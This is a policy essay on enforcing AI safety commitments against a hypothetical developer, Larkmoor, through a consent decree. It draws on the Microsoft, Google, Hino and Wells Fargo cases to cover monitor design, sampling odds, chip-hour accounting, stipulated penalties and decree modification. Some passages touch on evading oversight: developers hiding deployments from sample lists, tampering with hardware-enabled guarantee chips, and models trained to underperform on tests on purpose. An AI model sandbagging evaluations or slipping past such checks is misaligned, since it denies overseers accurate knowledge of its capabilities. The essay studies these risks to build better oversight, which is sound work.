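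The hardest duty to enforce required Microsoft to license its communications protocols, the rules Windows computers use to exchange information with servers, so that other companies' servers could work with Windows as well as Microsoft's own did. A licence was of little use without accurate instructions, and Microsoft had never written any, even for its own staff. It delivered the first 5,000 pages in August 2002, according to *Measuring Compliance with Compulsory Licensing Remedies in the American Microsoft Case* (Page and Childers, 2009).

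Reading the documentation wasn't enough to tell whether it was correct, so the committee's engineers tried to build working software from it. According to the Justice Department's *Joint Status Report on Microsoft's Compliance with the Final Judgments* (2006), they used only the documentation and the sources it cited, and reported every problem to Microsoft. By February 2006 they had reported more than 1,000 problems, of which over 700 were still open. In a second project, they set out to compare the documentation with real network traffic, and in January they captured about 40 terabytes of traffic at Microsoft's test labs in India.

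The second project also showed that inspectors may not know what to inspect, even with an office on the company's campus. The committee collected less data than it could have because it learned too late how Microsoft had set up one of the labs. It also discovered only after the January test that Microsoft ran significant tests at other sites.

The judge, Colleen Kollar-Kotelly, monitored compliance without waiting for anyone to allege a violation. In May 2003 she had ordered the parties to file joint status reports, with each side writing its own part and a full report due every six months, and she held regular hearings on them. From January 2006 Microsoft also sent her monthly progress figures. She did not need to understand the protocols to see that problems were arriving faster than Microsoft could solve them.

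In February 2006 Microsoft accepted a 60-day deadline for resolving problems that were blocking the committee's work. By May, the Justice Department reported, the committee had checked Microsoft's first answers to 58 of these problems and found that only five answers fully solved the problem. Microsoft assigned more senior engineers, and its success rate rose to about 66% for the latest 37 answers. But Robert Muglia, the senior vice president who reviewed the project, concluded that correcting errors one at a time would not produce satisfactory documentation in the foreseeable future, and Microsoft agreed to rewrite much of it.

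Microsoft also agreed to extend this part of the judgment by two years and to waive licence fees until the documentation was substantially complete. The Justice Department's *Joint Motion to Modify Final Judgment* (2006) asked the court to extend the committee members' terms and to order Microsoft to keep Muglia in charge of the rewrite. The plaintiffs said they were not accusing Microsoft of wilful and systematic violations. They obtained these changes without a contempt motion because the committee's figures left little room for dispute.

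In January 2008 the judge in the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia extended most of the other provisions too, at the request of a group of states and against the wishes of the Justice Department. The judge cited the "extreme and unforeseen delay" in the documentation, which everyone had expected by February 2003. Page and Childers note that nobody had asked the judge to find Microsoft out of compliance with the provision. Yet Microsoft had increased the staff working on it from 10 in July 2003 to 630 by January 2008.

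The Justice Department later sought another 18 months to ensure the quality of the documentation, and Microsoft agreed. The department's *Microsoft Antitrust Final Judgment Expires May 12* (2011) announced the end of the judgment, eight and a half years after it began.

The Justice Department's final *Joint Status Report on Microsoft's Compliance with the Final Judgments* (2011) counted 6,018 open problems identified by the committee as of December 31, 2010, far more than ever before. Between mid-January and April 2011, outsiders sent the plaintiffs four complaints. Three had no substance, and the states decided that the fourth needed no action. A judge relying only on complaints would not have known that the documentation still contained thousands of possible errors. Outsiders may have complained so little partly because the committee's earlier corrections had left them with less to complain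 about.

Page and Childers think the committee went too far. The number of problems it found depended partly on how hard its engineers looked, and the judge's requirement that the documentation be "certifiably complete, accurate, and useable" was close to a demand for perfection. They would have asked whether Microsoft was meeting the needs of real developers. Demand was modest. By February 2006 there were 25 licensees, and 12 of them were selling products.

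The criticism is weaker for AI safety, because a dangerous-capability test has no customers who would notice if it were bad. But it shows that a monitor needs a written standard for when the company has done enough. The committee partly adopted one in 2007. According to the Justice Department, the committee planned to judge the rewritten documents by the number and severity of new problems its engineers encountered.

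### Google's committee

The Microsoft model is back in use. In September 2025 Judge Amit Mehta, who had found that Google illegally maintained a monopoly in internet search, ordered the company to share some of its search data with competitors. His judgment creates a technical committee to help the plaintiffs enforce it, for example by advising on how to protect users' privacy when Google shares the data. Members need expertise in a combination of fields such as software engineering, artificial intelligence, economics and data security.

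The conflict-of-interest rules for Google's technical committee are looser than those for Microsoft's, probably because so few people have the right skills. Members may not have worked for Google or a competitor in the six months before they serve, and they may not go to work for one in the year after.

Google did not agree to this judgment. It lost at trial, appealed in January 2026 and asked to pause the data-sharing duties during the appeal. The government and most of the states also appealed. Microsoft had consented to its committee, and Judge Kollar-Kotelly later described much of the company's conduct as a model for parties in complex litigation. A company that signs a consent decree normally gives up its right to appeal, so the monitor can start work within weeks. Google's committee offers useful drafting ideas, but it is too new to provide evidence comparable to Microsoft's eight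 years of reports.

### Evidence that inspection changes conduct

Research on other kinds of organisation suggests that monitors can change behaviour as well as what courts learn about it. In *Going Local* (2020), the criminologist Li Sian Goh studied killings by American police departments that the Justice Department had investigated or reached agreements with. Agreements with a court-appointed monitor were associated with about 29% fewer deaths, while interventions without one showed no clear effect. This is the most direct evidence on decrees themselves, but the monitors were not assigned at random, and cities that accepted one may have been readier to reform.

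Random assignment solves that problem. In a 2012 paper in *Science*, David Levine, Michael Toffel and Matthew Johnson compared 409 workplaces in dangerous industries that California's workplace safety agency had randomly selected for inspection with 409 similar ones that were eligible but not selected. Inspection reduced injuries by 9.4% and the cost of injuries by 26%, with no detectable loss of jobs or sales. The inspectors could impose fines and employers could not predict their visits, so the result supports unannounced checks with consequences, not merely the presence of an outsider.

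An inspector whom the company chooses and pays may do more harm than good. The Indian state of Gujarat required certain plants to hire auditors to measure their pollution. In 2013, Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan reported a two-year experiment with 473 of these plants. About half the plants kept the usual system. For the rest, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and sent engineers to repeat some of their measurements. In the second year, the researchers also paid auditors more for accurate readings.

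Under the usual system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particles in smoke, but repeat measurements put the true figure at 59%. The new rules made auditors about 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant complied, and the plants cut their pollution. The experiment changed several rules at once, so it can't show which mattered most. Still, it is strong evidence that how honestly the same kind of auditor reports can depend on who hires and checks them, and it is consistent with the weak outside assessments of Facebook's privacy programme.

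### Terms for Larkmoor's monitor

The table compares the main choices in Microsoft's judgment with terms that would suit Larkmoor.

| Choice | Microsoft's committee | Larkmoor's monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Selection | Each side picks one member, and those two pick the third | The court appoints three people whom the state nominates; Larkmoor may object only to conflicts of interest |
| Payment | Microsoft pays fees that the plaintiffs approve | Larkmoor pays a yearly budget into a court account |
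| Access | Staff, documents, systems, premises and source code | The same, plus logs, internal models and unannounced visits |
| Reports | To the plaintiffs every six months, and at once on suspicion | To the state and the judge every quarter, and at once on suspicion |
| Secrets | Confidentiality agreements and no public statements | The same, with sensitive work done only on Larkmoor's premises |
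| Use in court | Findings inadmissible; members may not testify | Findings of fact admissible; settlement discussions not |

Larkmoor would probably insist on choosing one of the three members, as Microsoft did. The state could accept that, because the company's nominee may understand its systems best and would be in a minority. But the state should not let Larkmoor choose or dismiss the whole team.

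Sending reports to the judge as well as the state protects against a plaintiff that loses interest. In the Microsoft case, the states won the 2008 extension even though the federal government opposed it, partly because the court already had the facts from the status reports. If only one state had sued Larkmoor, and a new attorney general wanted to drop the matter, the judge could still read the monitor's report and call a hearing.

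Making the monitor's findings admissible would save the state from proving them again with its own experts, but Larkmoor's staff may be more guarded. A reasonable compromise is to admit what the monitor saw in logs and systems, but not what an engineer suggested while trying to fix a problem.

Cost is the most common objection to monitors. After Apple lost a case over e-book prices in 2013, it complained that its court-appointed monitor charged $1,100 an hour and had billed $138,432 for his first two weeks. The courts kept him in place. The Justice Department has since become more sympathetic to such complaints. In May 2025 the head of its Criminal Division told prosecutors to impose a monitor only where necessary, cap hourly rates, approve a budget in advance and meet the company and the monitor at least twice a year. The division also ended some existing monitorships early.

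That policy does not bind a state attorney general, but its budget rules are sensible, and Larkmoor would be more likely to accept a monitor with a fixed budget. A monitor that employed 20 engineers at $1 million each per year would cost $20 million a year, much less than training a leading model. The time of Larkmoor's own staff may cost more. More than 400 people at Microsoft were still working on the documentation in 2011, although much of that work also served its obligations in Europe.

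Finding the 20 engineers could be harder than paying them. Most people who understand frontier training work for a developer, have recently left one or hope to join one. The two-year ban on later employment in the Microsoft case would discourage many of them, especially since an AI researcher may give up a fortune in shares by not joining a developer. The shorter ban in the Google case is more realistic. The state could also recruit from universities and non-profit evaluators, and use less specialised staff to check access logs and approvals, since any good security auditor can read them.

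Monitors who spend years inside a company may also come to see things its way. Microsoft's judgment limited committee members to 30-month terms, but they could serve again, and the court later extended their second terms. Larkmoor's decree could require that one member be replaced each year and, as in Gujarat, that a second team be paid to repeat a few of the checks without warning.

A monitor could also leak secrets, or become a target for spies who want them. This is a serious risk with model weights, since a thief needs only one copy. But the monitor would rarely need to hold the weights. It could run tests on Larkmoor's machines, take away only the results, and have its access logged like everyone else's. An accidental leak of test methods is harder to prevent, and a confidentiality agreement helps only after the leak has done its damage.

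### Access that the company cannot withdraw

Developers have begun to let outside evaluators test their models without a court order. METR, a non-profit, has tested unreleased models for several of them, but on terms the developers accept. When it evaluated GPT-5 in August 2025, OpenAI gave it unusual access to information about how the model had been trained, but OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the report before it was published.

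In 2026 METR gained deeper access to AI companies, and Anthropic began to admit embedded evaluators under Amodei's plan. A reader commenting on a post by the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, called METR's position at Anthropic the only demonstrated example of employee-level access. The reader noted that this access is voluntary and revocable, so a company could narrow it once an audit threatened to restrict training. Another commenter added that the companies in METR's *Frontier Risk Report* could redact findings and withdraw, whereas the law gives bank examiners access that banks can't really refuse.

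These are readers' remarks, not METR's own account of its terms, but the problem they describe is real. An evaluator that depends on a company's invitation has a reason to avoid offending the company. A consent decree would remove that reason, because Larkmoor would be in contempt if it cancelled the monitor's badge. Cancelling the badge would also be one of the easiest breaches to prove, since the monitor would know about it right away.

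Such a monitor could carry out the third-party compliance reviews that Aidan Homewood and colleagues proposed in 2025, in which an independent outsider assesses whether a developer is following its own safety framework. They described minimalist, more ambitious and comprehensive approaches to four questions: who could carry out the review, what information the reviewer should see, how much to publish, and how the findings should affect decisions to develop or deploy a model. They expected reviews to improve compliance, but warned of security risks, costs and damage to a company's reputation. In *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) also named third-party evaluation as a key way to make AI developers more transparent.

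A decree could correct two weaknesses of a voluntary review. The developer decides whether to hold one, and the reviewer must apply the framework as written, including vague words such as "acceptable". Larkmoor's monitor would check the more precise terms of the decree. Its job would be narrower as a result, and Larkmoor might do something unwise that the decree permits. The monitor should be able to report that to the state too, so that the parties can consider it when they next revise the annexes.

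### What the monitor would inspect

Each of Larkmoor's promises leaves different traces, and for each one the monitor can do more than read documents.

| Promise | Records to inspect | Practical check | What it could still miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety report before release | Raw test results, drafts of the report, release approvals | Repeat some tests on the released model and compare the scores | Tests that were too easy from the start |
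| Testing before internal deployment | Training and evaluation logs, signed decisions, a list of models in use | Compare the fingerprint of each model in use with the test log | A model on machines that nobody listed |
| Protection of weights | Access logs, transfer approvals, staff permissions | Try to move a harmless dummy file without a second approval | A skilled thief who leaves no trace in the logs |

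The monitor helps most with enforcing the promise to test before internal deployment, where sworn reports and outside complaints are weak. With the fingerprints, it could have caught Larkmoor's March 1 deployment within days. It helps less with protecting weights, although it can find weak controls before weights are stolen.

Interviews matter because logs record what happened but seldom why. If the evaluation log shows that a test ended after ten minutes, the engineer who ran it may explain that it crashed or that her manager told her to stop it. Under Microsoft's judgment, employees could have a lawyer present at interviews. Larkmoor's engineers should have the same right, with a lawyer who represents them rather than the company.

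The Microsoft committee could also keep a complainant's name secret. A similar rule would let Larkmoor's staff raise a concern without going to their managers or a government office. A monitor also improves enforcement on complaint, because it can check an anonymous tip that the state could not act on alone.

### How many decisions to check

A monitor cannot examine everything. If it picks decisions at random from a large number, and a share *p* of them violate the decree, the chance that a sample of *n* decisions contains at least one violation is:

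Chance of finding a violation = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

When *p* is 5%, a monitor that recognises every violation it looks at will find at least one 64% of the time with a sample of 20, and 95% of the time with a sample of 60. The table also shows the results if the monitor recognises only half of the violations it looks at, and if violations are rare.

| Situation | Sample of 20 | Sample of 60 |
|---|---|---|
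| 5% of decisions violate the decree | 64% | 95% |
| 5% violate it, but the monitor recognises only half of those it sees | 40% | 78% |
| 1% of decisions violate the decree | 18% | 45% |
| One violation among 200 decisions | 10% | 30% |

A monitor who checks a random sample of decisions is likely to find violations that happen often but can easily miss one that happens only once. To have a 95% chance of finding a single violation among 200 decisions, the monitor would have to check 190 of them. This is a serious limitation for AI, where deploying one untested model could matter more than filing a hundred forms late.

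The monitor should therefore check all the most important decisions and sample the rest. Suppose 12 of Larkmoor's 200 decisions in a year concern the internal deployment of a new model. If the monitor checks those 12 and a random 28 of the others, 40 in all, it is certain to examine any violation among the 12 but has only a 15% chance of examining a single violation among the other 188. Larkmoor should not know in advance which of the 188 the monitor will choose.

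A company can hide a decision from even a perfect sample by leaving it off the list the sample is drawn from. Microsoft's committee had a similar problem, though not because of deliberate concealment, when it learned late about the other test labs. The monitor therefore needs some way to check that Larkmoor's list of models is complete.

One way to check for a large secret project is to account for how chips are used. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes a system in which a data centre keeps a register of what its chips did, and a verifier checks the register by rerunning some of the declared work on computers both sides trust. If the verified work accounts for most of the available chip time, too little remains for such a project.

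For example, 100,000 chips running for 30 days provide 72 million chip-hours. If Larkmoor's verified jobs add up to 70 million, the remaining 2 million are too few to train a model that needs 5 million, but Larkmoor could have used them to run a model it already had. The method is better for detecting a secret training run than for detecting unapproved use of a finished model, and it works only if the monitor knows about all of Larkmoor's chips, including rented ones.

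Scher and Thiergart also discuss secure areas within chips that run only code both sides have approved. A developer could use these to prove that the model it deployed was the model it tested, without showing anyone the weights. When they wrote, they expected simple versions to be available soon but thought existing chips might not withstand attack by a well-resourced state. They judged that most of the methods they surveyed needed years of research.

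Larkmoor's monitor would have an easier task than the one they had in mind, which was to let rival governments check on each other. The monitor would already be on site, and they stress that physical inspection can often replace technology that does not exist yet. They also expect interviews and whistleblower programmes to work well, and neither needs new hardware. A decree signed today could rely on site access, logs and interviews, and add better tools through the annexes as those tools mature.

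The monitor would make enforcement much more likely. In the earlier illustration, an outsider had a 5% chance of learning about a skipped test before internal deployment, and the court sanctioned 0.9% of such violations. If the monitor had a 90% chance of noticing the skipped test and always told the state, and the other chances stayed the same, the court would sanction 31.5%. The penalty needed to deter a breach worth $100 million would fall from $11.4 billion to about $317 million. Most violations would still go unpunished, mainly because the state in this illustration has only a 50% chance of going to court once it knows.

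## Automatic penalties, changes to the decree and its end

A state that knows about a breach may still do nothing, because a contempt motion takes so much work. A decree can reduce that work by setting the consequence of a breach in advance, so that the company has to go to court if it objects.

### Penalties agreed in advance

Environmental decrees have used stipulated penalties for decades. In a recent case, the United States alleged that Hino, a Japanese truck maker, spent about ten years altering emission test data for its engines or inventing it without running the tests. The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan's *Revised Consent Decree* (2025) settled the federal claims and some of California's. It sets a penalty for each of many possible violations. Hino must pay $2,000 a day for the first 14 days a report is late, $5,000 a day from the 15th to the 30th, and $10,000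 a day after that.

If Larkmoor filed a safety report 30 days late under the same terms, it would owe:

(14 × $2,000) + (16 × $5,000) = $108,000

After 60 days the total would be $408,000.

The penalty starts to accrue the day after the report was due and stops when the company files it. Nobody has to ask the judge to impose it, but the United States must demand payment in writing and identify the violation. Hino then has 30 days to pay. Each government may waive its own share, and no court can review that choice.

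If Hino disputes a penalty, it first negotiates with the governments for up to 20 days. The two sides then exchange written statements, and the governments' position binds Hino unless it asks the judge for a review within 30 days. In court, Hino has to prove that it complied. On some technical questions, such as whether a plan was adequate, it has to show that the regulators' view was arbitrary or unlawful. In a contempt case, the burden of proof would be on the state. The penalties keep growing during the dispute, so a company that expects to lose gains little by stalling.

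The late-report rates would not deter a developer that could gain $100 million by releasing a model a month early. But Hino's decree has much larger penalties for graver failures. Hino must pay $1 million for each report that contains a knowingly false statement, $50 million per engine family if it again installs devices that defeat pollution controls, and $300 million if it misses the deadline for an approved repair to one group of engines. A safety decree needs a similar range, with small penalties for late paperwork and, for deploying an untested model, penalties larger than the likely gain. Otherwise Larkmoor could treat the penalty as a fee for breaking the rules. Hino must still perform its duties after it pays, and the governments can still ask the court to hold it in contempt.

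Hino can avoid a penalty if events beyond its control caused the delay, but it must give notice within seven days, and lack of money is no excuse. Larkmoor's decree should also exclude pressure from a competitor's launch as an excuse, because it is the one an AI developer is most likely to offer.

### Restrictions that last until the company shows it has complied

A penalty lets a company act first and pay later, while a restriction can stop it from acting until it shows that it meets a condition. The best-known recent example of such a restriction is the limit that the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, placed on Wells Fargo's size after a scandal over sham customer accounts. The bank could not grow beyond the $1.95 trillion in assets it held at the end of 2017, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Fed caps growth at Wells Fargo over sham accounts, other consumer abuses* (2018). It could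 still take deposits and make loans. The bank agreed to the limit in an administrative consent order.

The Federal Reserve's *Order to Cease and Desist Issued Upon Consent* (2018) set out what the bank had to do to have the limit removed. The bank had 60 days to submit plans for improving its directors' oversight and its control of risk. Once the Federal Reserve had accepted the plans in writing, the bank had to carry them out and have an outside expert review the results. The limit would stay until the Federal Reserve confirmed in writing that the bank had met every condition.

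The order called for the outside review by September 30, 2018, but the limit lasted until May 30, 2025, according to the Federal Reserve's *Order Removing Growth Restriction in Cease and Desist Order Issued Upon Consent*. The Federal Reserve (2026) announced that the rest of the 2018 order ended in March 2026, after a second outside review. The long delay may mean that the bank's problems ran deep, that the limit put too little pressure on the bank to act quickly, or that its supervisors were hard to satisfy.

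In those seven years the Federal Reserve never had to prove a new violation to keep the limit in place. Any doubt about the bank's progress counted against the bank, whereas in a contempt case a fair doubt about what the order requires protects the company. The Federal Reserve imposed the limit the day before its chair, Janet Yellen, left office, and it lasted through two changes of president. Lifting it required an official to sign a decision, whereas officials can stop enforcing an ordinary decree by doing nothing.

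The limit was also easy to check, because Wells Fargo already reported its total assets every quarter on a standard form. The Federal Reserve could adjust the limit too. During the pandemic, it let the bank exclude loans made under an emergency programme for businesses, but required the bank to hand over agreed amounts from those loans to the Treasury or a non-profit.

Larkmoor's decree could use the same method for its promise to test models. It could forbid internal deployment of a new model until Larkmoor has filed the results of every test in Annex A and the monitor has confirmed in writing that the digital fingerprint in the report matches the model. The state would then have to show only that Larkmoor was using the model without a confirmation on file, rather than prove that a test was missing.

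The parties also have to decide what happens if the monitor doesn't reply. Under Hino's decree, its compliance plan counts as approved if regulators don't respond within 60 days, but if they don't respond to its plan for offsetting pollution within 90 days, Hino may treat that plan as rejected and start a dispute. Either period would be too long for Larkmoor, which could announce a new model within weeks of first using it. Five working days would be more realistic. Silence could count as approval for most models, so that a slow monitor doesn't hold up routine work, and as refusal for any model that scores above a danger threshold in the annex.

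### Somebody still has to know

An automatic term takes effect when a stated event happens, but if nobody knows about the event, nobody will demand the penalty or enforce the ban.

A ban that lifts when a company files a report gives the company a strong reason to file a false one, as Hino's history shows. US law already barred Hino from selling engines without a certificate from the Environmental Protection Agency, and it had to submit test results to get one. According to the government's complaint, Hino obtained certificates with altered or invented data for model years 2010 to 2019, covering about 105,000 highway engines. The monitor would catch a report on the wrong model by checking the fingerprint, but would have to repeat some of the tests to catch invented scores.

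The earlier example of a test skipped before internal deployment can show how much automatic penalties add. Suppose, again only for illustration, that they raise the chance that the state acts from 0.5 to 0.9, because a letter takes less work than a motion, and the chance that the state wins from 0.7 to 0.9, because Larkmoor has to prove that it complied.

| Terms in the decree | Chance that the state learns of the breach | Share of breaches sanctioned | Penalty needed to deter a $100 million breach |
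|---|---|---|---|
| Complaints and contempt | 2.5% | 0.9% | $11.4 billion |
| Complaints and automatic penalties | 2.5% | 2.0% | $4.9 billion |
| Monitor and contempt | 90% | 31.5% | $317 million |
| Monitor and automatic penalties | 90% | 72.9% | $137 million |

Automatic penalties barely help with a breach that only insiders can see, unless there is a monitor. With a monitor, they more than double the share of breaches that the state can punish and lower the necessary penalty to an amount that a large developer might conceivably accept.

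### Commitments built into chips

In principle, hardware could enforce a promise even if no one noticed a breach. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes sealing each AI chip in a case with a second processor that handles all data going in and out. The second processor could certify facts about the chip's work, for example that a model took less than a certain amount of computation to train, without revealing anything else about the model. It could also stop the chip from continuing to train a model that scored too high on a test of dangerous capabilities, or disable the chip if an authorised update didn't arrive every three months. Any attempt to open the case would erase the secret keys inside.

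With such chips, Larkmoor's computers could block any model that the monitor had not approved. This would be a fully self-executing term, but it would be hard to write. The chips have to run an unapproved model to test it, so the rule would need to distinguish testing from ordinary use in a way the chips could apply without an engineer's explanation.

The proposal was far from ready when it appeared in April 2025. Petrie and colleagues were confident that some version of it could work, but expected early versions to compromise on security and support only simpler rules. The security features sold with AI chips did not yet cover work spread across many chips, which is how developers train frontier models. There was also no reliable way to stop a developer from training a model to do badly on a test deliberately.

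A determined developer could also get around the system. In *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), Aarne and Petrie consider companies or states that secretly tamper with chips or stockpile ordinary ones. They suggest thoroughly testing perhaps one in every thousand devices to catch compromised ones. Inspectors would have a 63% chance of testing at least one compromised device if there were 1,000, but only about a 1% chance if there were ten, and a single one might be enough to steal a model. The parties to a decree could agree to add chips with hardware-enabled guarantees through the annexes once outsiders have tried hard to break them, but the decree should not depend on them until then.

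### Changing terms that have aged

The parties to Hino's decree can change it by written agreement, though a material change also needs the judge's approval. If one side refuses, the other has to persuade the judge under Rule 60(b) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure. The most important part, Rule 60(b)(5), lets a court release a party from a judgment when applying it in future "is no longer equitable".

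Courts used to make it very difficult to change a decree. In 1932, two of the meatpackers bound by the 1920 decree asked for looser terms, and the Supreme Court refused because they had not made "a clear showing of grievous wrong". *Rufo v. Inmates of Suffolk County Jail* (1992) set a more flexible standard. Officials in Boston had agreed to build a jail with single cells, but the number of prisoners grew faster than forecast, and the sheriff asked to put two people in some cells. The Court held that a party seeking a change must show that the facts or the law have changed significantly, and that the new terms must be suitably tailored to what has changed. New facts may be enough if they make compliance much more onerous, make the decree unworkable, or make enforcing it harmful to the public interest.

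Under *Rufo*, a party ordinarily can't have a decree changed because of events that it expected when it signed. Suppose that Larkmoor signs in January 2027, and that a year later every new model gets full marks on the Annex A test for hacking skill. The test has become useless, but Larkmoor surely knew that models would improve. A judge might decide that Larkmoor had accepted this risk, or she might reason that neither side could have predicted which test would fail first. If she did allow a change, she would probably approve a harder test and reject a request to drop testing for hacking skill altogether. Until she ruled, Larkmoor would have to keep running the old test, and the state could not insist on a better one.

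The six-monthly review of the annexes avoids most of this. A new test adopted through the decree's own procedure carries out what the parties agreed, so nobody has to prove that circumstances have changed. The parties then need Rule 60(b)(5) only for problems that the procedure can't solve, such as a type of model that the definitions no longer cover.

A state may also want to make a decree stricter. In 1968 the Supreme Court allowed the government to seek tougher terms against United Shoe Machinery because a decree had not restored competition after ten years. But that decree followed a trial. Larkmoor consented to its decree and could object that it never agreed to the new duties, which is another reason to write the power to update tests into the original agreement.

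*Horne v. Flores* (2009) made it easier to end some orders. The case concerned how Arizona taught pupils who were still learning English. By five votes to four, the Supreme Court held that the lower courts had focused too much on whether the state had spent the money the orders required. They should have asked whether Arizona was now obeying the underlying federal law by other means. If it was, and the improvement would last, the orders should end. The majority relied heavily on respect for elected state governments, which a company can't claim. Larkmoor could still argue, after several years of clean reports, that the decree had achieved its purpose.

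A new statute could give Larkmoor a better argument. Under *Rufo*, a change in the law can justify new terms, and a court must change any term that has become illegal under federal law. If Congress required the same tests from every developer, Larkmoor could reasonably ask the court to drop the duplicate duties. If Congress instead barred states from regulating frontier models, Larkmoor would probably ask the court to end the decree. The state would reply that a company may keep a promise even if state law could not impose the same duty.

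The parties can also decide in advance how the decree will end. Hino can ask to end its decree only after at least five years, and only if it has completed its repairs, met its other duties and paid what it owes. If the federal government disagrees, Hino has to take the dispute to the judge. In a developer's decree, conditions like these are safer than a fixed expiry date, such as the one in Live Nation's 2010 decree, because poor compliance delays the end.

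### When the plaintiff loses interest

An election can lead to the end of a settlement before its terms become outdated. The FTC brought its case against Rytr in September 2024 and set the resulting order aside on December 22, 2025. The order had banned the company from offering AI services likely to help people write false reviews, according to Bloomberg Law's *FTC Vacates Order Limiting AI Tool for Holding Back Innovation* (2025).

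Inside Privacy's *FTC Sets Aside Rytr Final Order* traces the decision to the Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025. Under the plan, the FTC had to review all its final orders, consent decrees and injunctions, and seek to change or cancel any that "unduly burden AI innovation". Rytr's order was the first it set aside. The FTC concluded that the conduct alleged in its own complaint had not broken the law and that the order did not benefit consumers. Rytr agreed with the decision. The two commissioners who voted for it were both Republicans, and the other three seats were empty, as Broadband Breakfast's *FTC Vacates Consent Order Against AI Company Rytr* (2025) reported. The FTC's rules let it reopen a final order whenever the public interest or a change in facts or law warrants it, according to the law firm Alston & Bird.

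The FTC may have been right to cancel its order against Rytr, since honest businesses can also use a tool that drafts reviews. But it could use the same procedure to cancel an order about dangerous capabilities. Even when an agency has to ask a judge to end a decree, the judge often agrees. In 2020, for example, a judge in New York ended the decades-old antitrust decrees against the Hollywood studios at the Justice Department's request.

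A settlement is weakest between the parties' signing and the judge's entry of it. Louisville signed a proposed decree on police reform in late December 2024 (WKMS, 2026), and Minneapolis reached a similar one. Both followed federal investigations that found unconstitutional policing. On May 21, 2025, the U.S. Department of Justice announced that it would abandon both cases, withdraw those findings and close investigations into six other police forces. It argued that the investigators had relied on flawed methods and incomplete data, and that the decrees would have imposed years of micromanagement by courts and expensive monitors.

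The judge in Minneapolis dismissed the case six days later and barred the department from bringing it again. In his *Order* (2025), Magnuson doubted that there had ever been a real dispute, since the city and the government wanted the same result. He cited *United States v. Johnson*, in which a landlord arranged a lawsuit against himself. He also had grave misgivings about the decree itself, writing that it would have let city leaders blame the court for the failings of the police and that the $750,000 a year for a monitor would have been better spent on officers.

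The Louisville judge did not rule on the department's motion to dismiss until December 31. In the motion, the department conceded that it had not presented enough evidence for its own allegations and said that the city meant to make substantially all the changes anyway. The judge granted the motion, ruling that responsibility for the police must remain with the city's "elected representatives and the people they serve", as Newsday reported.

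Because no judge had entered either decree, the department did not have to show changed circumstances under *Rufo*. It only had to ask permission to drop its own lawsuits. Hino's settlement faced the same risk. The parties signed it in January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, and the judge entered it on May 20, the day before the department gave up the police cases. The new officials evidently did not object to it. A state that settles with Larkmoor should ask the judge to enter the decree quickly and make Larkmoor's duties start on signature, as some of Hino's did.

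### Whether a decree should outlast an election

The democratic argument for letting officials drop old settlements is that voters who elect a new government expect its policies to change, and a decree can let an outgoing administration bind its successor without passing a law. Louisville's leaders signed after the 2024 presidential election, when it was clear that the next administration might disagree. In *Horne* the Supreme Court also worried that such orders can tie state officials to their predecessors' policy preferences.

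The argument is strongest when the defendant is a government, because a decree then takes decisions about public services away from the people's representatives. A decree against Larkmoor would instead take decisions away from a company. A new attorney general could no longer cancel the company's duties alone, but legislators could still change the law, and Larkmoor could then ask the judge to adjust the decree.

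Cancelling a decree early could also be unfair. Larkmoor would have made its promises in exchange for an end to the lawsuit. If a friendlier attorney general cancelled the promises after a year, Larkmoor would keep that benefit and owe nothing in return. The better view is that a decree with a private company should bind for a fixed and fairly short term, perhaps five years, and that a new government should have to give a judge its reasons for ending it sooner.

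Even that rule can't force a reluctant plaintiff to enforce a decree. A second plaintiff is a better safeguard. Minneapolis had made a similar agreement with Minnesota's human rights department in 2023, which stayed in force after the federal withdrawal. The mayor then ordered city staff to carry out the federal reforms that the state agreement neither covered nor contradicted, according to the City of Minneapolis' *Department of Justice consent decree* (2025). A later mayor could rescind that order but not the state agreement.

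Adding a state to a federal decree as a plaintiff would not be enough. California was a plaintiff against Hino, and the federal government can't waive California's share of the penalties. But only the federal government can send the demand for payment, and it only has to consult California before agreeing that the decree should end. If the federal government stopped sending demands, California would still have to go to court.

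Larkmoor's decree should therefore let each plaintiff demand the full penalty, but require Larkmoor to pay it only once. Ending the decree early should require every plaintiff's consent, unless the judge finds good reason to do without it. Two or three states with different politics would be safer than one state and the federal government. If each of three states independently had a 30% chance of losing interest within five years, the chance of all three losing interest would be under 3%. In practice their decisions would be linked, because a recession or a national campaign against AI regulation could change minds in all three at once. More plaintiffs also mean more disagreements about what the terms require, so Larkmoor could fairly ask them to choose one office to answer its questions.
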